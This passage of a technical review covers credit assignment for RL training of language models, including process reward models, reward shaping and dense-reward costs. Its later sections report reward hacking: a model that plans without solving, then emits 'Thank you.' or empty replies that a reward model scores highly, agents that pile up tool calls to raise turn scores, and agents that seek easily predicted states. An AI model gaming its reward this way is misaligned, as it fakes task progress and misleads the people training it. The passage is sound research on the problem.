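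Ding and colleagues instead adjust for the model's ability. They found that labels placing the first error too early came mostly from problems the model could rarely solve, so they drop those problems. Near the apparent error, they also divide a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. A correct step from which a weak model reaches the right answer 18% of the time scores 0.9 if the model solves the whole problem 20% of the time. A wrong step from which a strong model reaches the right answer 30% of the time scores 0.33 if that model solves the whole problem 90% of the time. The adjusted scores rank the correct step higher, even though its raw success rate is lower.

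With 197,000 solutions, this method scored 59.1 on ProcessBench. The same base model scored 28.9 when trained on Math-Shepherd's 445,000 solutions and 56.5 when trained on human labels from PRM800K. The method's lead over human labels came from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench it scored 45.9, compared with 50.7 for human labels. SCAN's much lower score in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* may be due to different training solutions.

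Running rollouts at every token takes too much compute. Eight completions for each of ten steps is 80 completions, but eight for each token of a 23,000-token response would be 184,000. Detecting small effects also takes many more than eight. In the Berlin Wall example, eight completions on each side would usually reveal the 75-point drop at "7", but the 10-point drop at "on" would need about 100 on each side to reach twice its standard error.

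*CREDO* (2026) therefore predicts the credit for most of an agent's decisions and runs real replays only for those where a wrong prediction would matter most. Even a replay isn't exact. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that feeding a prefix back into a model gives slightly different predictions from the original run, because rounding depends on how the hardware groups the calculations.

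### Marks made by people

The most direct evidence comes from asking people to mark where the fault is. Depending on the instructions, they mark either errors or whatever they disliked. Wu and colleagues asked labellers to mark specific kinds of fault, and the labellers agreed with each other more on these than on comparisons of whole responses.

CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators mark anything they liked or disliked in 277 long responses and tick reasons from a list. The annotators marked 1,303 disliked spans and only 145 liked ones. When all the annotators worked on the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Their agreement on exact spans was negligible.

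This measure overstates how much the annotators disagreed. It counts two annotators as disagreeing when they mark the same mistake with slightly different boundaries, and nobody had to mark every fault. CH-Wang and colleagues think annotators would often have endorsed each other's marks. Because annotators could leave faults unmarked, an unmarked token is unlabelled, not negative. The marks cover about 115,000 words in total, or roughly 80 words per span, so they locate a passage rather than a token.

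Marking added little time. Annotators took 455 seconds per pair to mark both responses and choose the better one, compared with 419 seconds just to choose. They presumably spent most of that time reading, so marking may add a larger percentage to the time needed for short answers.

A few marks were enough to improve a model. CH-Wang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite the disliked spans one at a time, and trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. After training on 277 such pairs, the model had an Elo rating of 1620 from human judges, compared with 1465 for a model trained on 277 ordinary preferences. With that gap, the first model would be expected to beat the second in about 71% of comparisons, though the ratings are uncertain because they come from 263 comparisons among seven models. Using all 1,303 pairs raised the rating only to 1634.

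This shows that a few marks can produce good training pairs, but not that they can train an accurate token scorer. FRACTAL provides some evidence on accuracy, since its scorer was more accurate when trained on a fifth of the sentence labels in QA-Feedback than when trained on all the preferences and similarity priors. Marks can also help choose between methods. With 200 marked responses, one can estimate to within about seven percentage points how often a method's most-blamed token falls inside a marked span.

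### Planting known faults

A more controlled test would insert the faults deliberately. It could start with responses that people have checked, replace a true detail with a false one in half of them, and record which tokens changed. The other half should get harmless edits, such as swapping one true phrase for another, so that a method can't succeed by detecting signs of editing. Some faults should also be arbitrary, such as the word "teal", with a judge who rejects any response containing it. A method that finds false dates but not "teal" is relying on knowledge already in the model rather than on the labels.

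The next step is to vary what appears alongside the faults, much as Raff and Holt did with their decoys. Suppose 500 faulty responses all contain the same harmless phrase. Adding the phrase to 0, 5, 50 or 250 of the 500 clean responses sets γ for that phrase to 0, 1%, 9% or 33%. When γ is 0, a method that uses only the labels has no evidence for choosing between the phrase and an arbitrary fault. If it reliably picks the fault, the reason must be its built-in assumptions or a flaw in the test. Omissions and contradictions need separate groups, because the right answer may be a position in the text or a pair of sentences.

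Three useful results would be how often the most-blamed token is a planted one, how well the scores rank planted tokens above the others within faulty responses, and how much blame the harmless phrase receives. Response-level accuracy should appear alongside them, to show when a method classifies a response correctly but blames the wrong tokens.

The location of a planted error is the right target only for methods that claim to find errors. A rollout method should be compared with the effect measured from several hundred completions, since a model may recover easily from a planted error. For an editing method, one can count how many planted tokens the editor changed and how many of its changes were to planted tokens. These counts would directly test the assumption behind the two edit-based methods.

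Results should also be reported separately for each response length, such as 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. A random guess finds a single faulty token 2% of the time at 50 tokens and 0.02% of the time at 5,000. In one set of runs, half of the responses should be faulty at every length, with clean text filling the rest of each faulty response, to show whether a method can still find a fault in a long response. In another set, the rate of faults per token should stay the same. If one token in 1,000 is faulty and faults are independent, the judge accepts 95% of responses at 50 tokens but only 0.7% at 5,000, so these runs would show how quickly the labels become uninformative as responses get longer. With 400 faulty responses at each length, the hit rates would be accurate to about five percentage points.

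## Whether training needs correct token blame

Few researchers run tests like this. Most train a language model on the token scores and check whether the model improves. Training can often work without correct token blame, so this check often doesn't test whether the blame is correct.

### When a wrong allocation does no harm

Potential-based shaping moves credit between tokens but keeps each response's total, so it doesn't change which model is best. *RED* (2024), the later version of R3HF, uses this argument to defend its token rewards. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) similarly proves that the model that maximises its dense reward, which favours actions common in successful runs, also maximises the original outcome reward. The dense reward can therefore speed up learning without changing which model is best.

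The average update stays the same too, provided each token's coefficient is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end. If the outcome reward R arrives at the end, shaping changes this sum from R to R − Φ, where Φ is the potential of the prefix before the token. Φ doesn't depend on which token the model writes next, so it works like the baseline in REINFORCE.

Suppose a model always writes "The Wall fell in 198" and then picks "9" or "7" with equal probability. The judge gives 1 for "9" and 0 for "7". The update to the log-odds of "9" is half the coefficient if the model wrote "9" and minus half the coefficient if it wrote "7".

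| Reward for "198" | Reward for "9" | Reward for "7" | Update after "9" | Update after "7" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | −9 | −10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

In the last row, the right digit gets almost as much blame as the wrong one and the harmless "198" gets a large reward, but the average update is the same. The individual updates are noisier, so bringing the standard error down to half the average update takes 1,444 samples with the last allocation, compared with 4 with the first.

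Rewards for individual turns can add up to the correct total and still make no sense as blame. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) divides a conversation's reward among its turns and gives the final turn the remainder. If a successful conversation earns 1 and the earlier turns received a total of 1.3, the final turn gets −0.3, even if nothing was wrong with it.

### What outcome labels are enough for

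Imperfect step rewards can also be good enough when a learner has to infer them from labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied a learner that sees only the total reward of each recorded run. It fits step rewards whose sums match the totals and then uses them to find a better policy, which for text means a better language model. Their main theorem bounds the error in a policy's predicted average total:

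error ≤ constant · H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of runs, and N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. C is the largest ratio, across all combinations of a state and an action, of how often the new policy reaches that combination to how often the policy that produced the data does. The coverage condition is that C must be finite, and preferably small.

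Methods that see the reward at every step depend on the same C. Jia and colleagues therefore conclude that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. They suspect any practical advantage of step labels comes from weak algorithms. But keeping the bound fixed requires n to grow with H³, which is 1,000 for ten steps and 8 million for 200.

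The theorem doesn't show that the fitted step rewards are correct, because errors at different steps can cancel. The proof shows why this is mostly harmless. Suppose many beginnings lead to the same state and many endings follow it. For the errors to cancel in nearly every combination, the error built up before that state must be nearly the same for every beginning. This accumulated error then depends only on the state, like a potential, so the errors also cancel in a new policy's runs.

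This argument is much weaker for text, where the state is the whole prefix, so each state can be reached in only one way. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, with tokens as actions, C essentially becomes the largest ratio between the probabilities of whole responses. If training makes each token of a 200-token response 10% more likely, the ratio for that response is 1.1^200, or about 190 million. The comparison between the two kinds of label still holds, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful for either. For preferences, the bound also grows with e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total, and it applies only to data collected in advance.

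### When the allocation changes the result

Some allocations do change which response is best. Jia and colleagues prove that this can happen when each step is rewarded by its rollout success rate, which is a common method. In a version of their example, a model can solve a problem by algebra or with a diagram, then finish carefully or carelessly. Algebra always succeeds with a careful finish and never with a careless one. The diagram succeeds two thirds of the time with a careful finish and half the time with a careless one. The rollouts come from an older model that chooses algebra and always finishes carelessly.

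| Choice | True success rate | Sum of rollout success rates | Sum of changes in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Diagram, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Adding up success rates makes the diagram look better, because the older model could never finish the algebra. A model trained on this sum would lose a third of its successes. Adding up the changes in success rate gives the right answer. Jia and colleagues prove that this works whichever model does the rollouts, because the changes always add up to the true total minus a constant.

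Training algorithms can also break the guarantee. With discounting, each reward counts slightly less than the one before it, by a factor of γ. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that the shaping term must then be γΦ(new prefix) − Φ(old prefix). If the term omits γ, and the potential is 1 from the first token of a wrong answer until just before its end, the first token earns 1 and the last earns −1. With γ = 0.99, that −1 counts as −0.83 in an answer of 20 tokens but only −0.14 in one of 200, so training favors the longer wrong answer.

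Clipping can remove the signal. If the trainer limits every reward to between −5 and 5, the allocation of 10, −9 and −10 becomes 5, −5 and −5. Both digits then get the same reward, so the model learns nothing about which year is right.

GRPO's division by the spread of the scores caused the most dramatic failure. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores. At each step, the agent predicted its next observation and earned 0.1 times the improvement in its prediction score. These rewards nearly cancel over a run, so they can change the run's total reward by at most 0.1.

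But when every run in a group fails, these small rewards may be the main difference between them. Suppose four failed runs earn 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and rewards a tenth as large would give exactly the same numbers. In Wang's experiments, cutting the factor from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference, and the agents ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. They had learned to stay where the next observation was easy to predict. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to that of ordinary training. (The invariance theorem didn't strictly apply even before the division, because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions.)

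The theorem also doesn't cover methods that multiply a response's coefficient by token weights, such as MRTPO. These methods can change the average update even when they preserve the response's total credit.

### How models exploit step rewards

A reward model can locate errors well and still be a bad training target. The reward model in *Stop Summation*, trained on the human step labels in PRM800K, scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best result for such models in the original ProcessBench paper. But training a language model to maximise the sum of the reward model's step rewards failed almost immediately.

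One response from training shows why. The first three steps plan the solution, and the next six carry it out. The first error is in step 5. The reward model correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores.

| Step | Reward | Sum from this step on | Sum after weighting towards the lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
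| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training with the plain sum makes the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, so the model learns to plan but never solves the problem.

The remedy is to judge a response by its worst step. The researchers multiply each reward r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), so that low rewards dominate, and add up the results as before. The last column uses T = 1. As T approaches zero, every step up to the worst one gets the lowest reward, here −0.70, and every later step gets zero. This assigns blame poorly, since it penalises the sound planning steps as heavily as the error, but it stops the model from increasing its reward by adding steps that look good.

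With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training on the plain sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. The minimum-based version remained stable for over 200 steps and reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on final answers alone. It also needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. That figure doesn't include the computation needed to run the reward model or the work of collecting its human labels.

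The minimum delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. Around step 270, the model began giving replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow, so it scores these replies highly. The benchmark scores come from the best saved checkpoint, so they don't reflect this collapse.

Adding final-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average over the other four benchmarks was 46.0 with both kinds of reward, 45.4 with step rewards alone and 45.3 with final-answer rewards alone. The evidence that using the minimum avoids early collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that step rewards produce a better final model.

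Later work supports the warning more than the specific remedy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, restates the finding and adds that every extra shaping term gives the model something new to exploit. *PRPO* (2026) reports consistent gains over GRPO from aligning step rewards with outcomes. It also gives a proof, which it calls incomplete, that training on step rewards alone may collapse. Neither paper repeats the comparison between the sum and the minimum.

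Models often exploit rewards by producing longer outputs. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs. For example, if each plausible step adds 0.1 and a correct answer adds 1, a wrong solution with 20 plausible steps scores 2.0, while a correct one with five scores 1.5.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, observed something similar when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. A language model scored each of the agent's turns, and the researchers added these scores to the outcome reward with a fixed weight. In a second run, they reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

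| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

When the turn scores had a fixed weight, they kept rising while the outcomes got worse. The agent kept inspecting footage and calling tools, and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. Turn scores seem to have been useful early guidance but a poor long-term goal. On the three shorter tasks, removing them partway through gave an average of 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from never using them.

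### Whether dense rewards save computation

Even accurate step rewards may use more compute than they save. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training methods in 1,668 runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters, and fixed their main hypotheses in advance. To compute their main dense reward, they cut each solution at five points, generated four completions from each point, and credited each segment with the change in success rate.

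On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the completions used 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points ahead. Using one completion per cut reduced GRPO's leads to 6.8 and 2.2 points. The researchers also trained with four kinds of dense reward for as long as ordinary GRPO took to use its full token budget, and none did better than GRPO.

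These results come from small models and mathematics problems, and Singh and colleagues adapted published methods instead of reproducing them exactly. A way of scoring steps that uses fewer resources could still be worthwhile.

They also showed that training can fail even when the credit points in the right direction. In a separate experiment, they gave the dense reward a large weight and repeatedly compared its update with an independent estimate of the best direction. The cosine similarity, whose maximum is 1, never fell below 0.969, but accuracy dropped from 25% to 12%. The model had moved much further from its starting point than in runs with a small weight, so the researchers suspect it over-optimised the reward.

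### What each use of the scores requires

To speed up training, the scores need to push the model in the right direction on average, with little noise. In the table of digits, the best allocation sets each prefix's potential to its expected final score. A token's reward is then its effect on what follows, so a correct token such as "on" can still get some blame.

Choosing among finished responses depends even less on correct token blame. If the choice depends on the sum of the token scores, every token could have the wrong score without changing which response is chosen. This is one reason the reward models in the earlier mathematics results were almost equally good at choosing solutions but differed greatly in how well they found errors.

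A tool that shows people where an error is must always locate it correctly. If it highlights "Crowds" in the answer about the Wall, an editor may delete a true sentence and leave the wrong year, 1987, in place. Such scores don't help the editor, even if they add up to the right total or would train a good model.

### What a better model shows about blame

A model can improve after training on token scores even if the scores don't blame the right tokens. The gain may instead come from the extra computation used for rollouts, judges and additional updates. Accounting for that computation can reverse a result, as when the 1.5-point lead became a 14.3-point deficit. An undertuned baseline can also make a token-level method look better than it is. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Singh and colleagues raised the accuracy of ordinary GRPO by 1.9 points just by doubling its learning rate, a gain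 as large as some reported for token-level methods.

The gain may also come from regularisation, where an extra training signal steadies learning regardless of its content. Wang tested this by using the next observation as an additional prediction task instead of a reward. With the true observations, a 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 68.6% of the time. With meaningless replacements, such as shuffled observations or random words, the average was 78.8%. A second pair of runs gave 57.9% and 67.9%. The extra training seemed to help for reasons other than the information in the observations. Without the meaningless replacements for comparison, the improvement would have looked like evidence that the observations were useful.

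Response length can distort a comparison too. In the main experiments by Singh and colleagues, the limit of 380 tokens cut off 73% of the model's initial solutions, so every method partly taught the model to finish within the limit. When they raised the limit to 768 tokens, the dense reward's deficit at equal tokens fell from 14.3 points to 6.6. A token method could score well under a tight limit mainly by teaching the model to be brief, or score well with a judge who likes detail by encouraging long answers.

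Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about quality. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides a control for this by rewarding each response based on a coin flip. If a model improves as much with coin flips as with token scores, the gain is not evidence that the scores are right.

The most relevant control for testing whether blame must fall on the correct tokens is to shuffle the same weights among the tokens. In the database experiment by Zhai and colleagues, shuffling removed the gain. *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which divides credit among regions of video frames, reports a score of 57.69 with the weights in their original positions, 54.54 with equal weights and 53.70 with shuffled weights. The paper notes that shuffling also changed the distribution of the weights, because a smoothing step followed it. Finer credit was not always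 better, since the finest version scored 55.10, below the 56.47 for weights that varied only by frame.

A clean shuffling test can show that the placement of credit matters for training, but not that the credit falls on errors, because placing it where the chance of success changes would also help. If a method brings no gain, that is equally weak evidence that its blame is wrong. The scores could be correct but take too much compute to produce, or the model might have learned just as much from whole-response rewards given enough samples.
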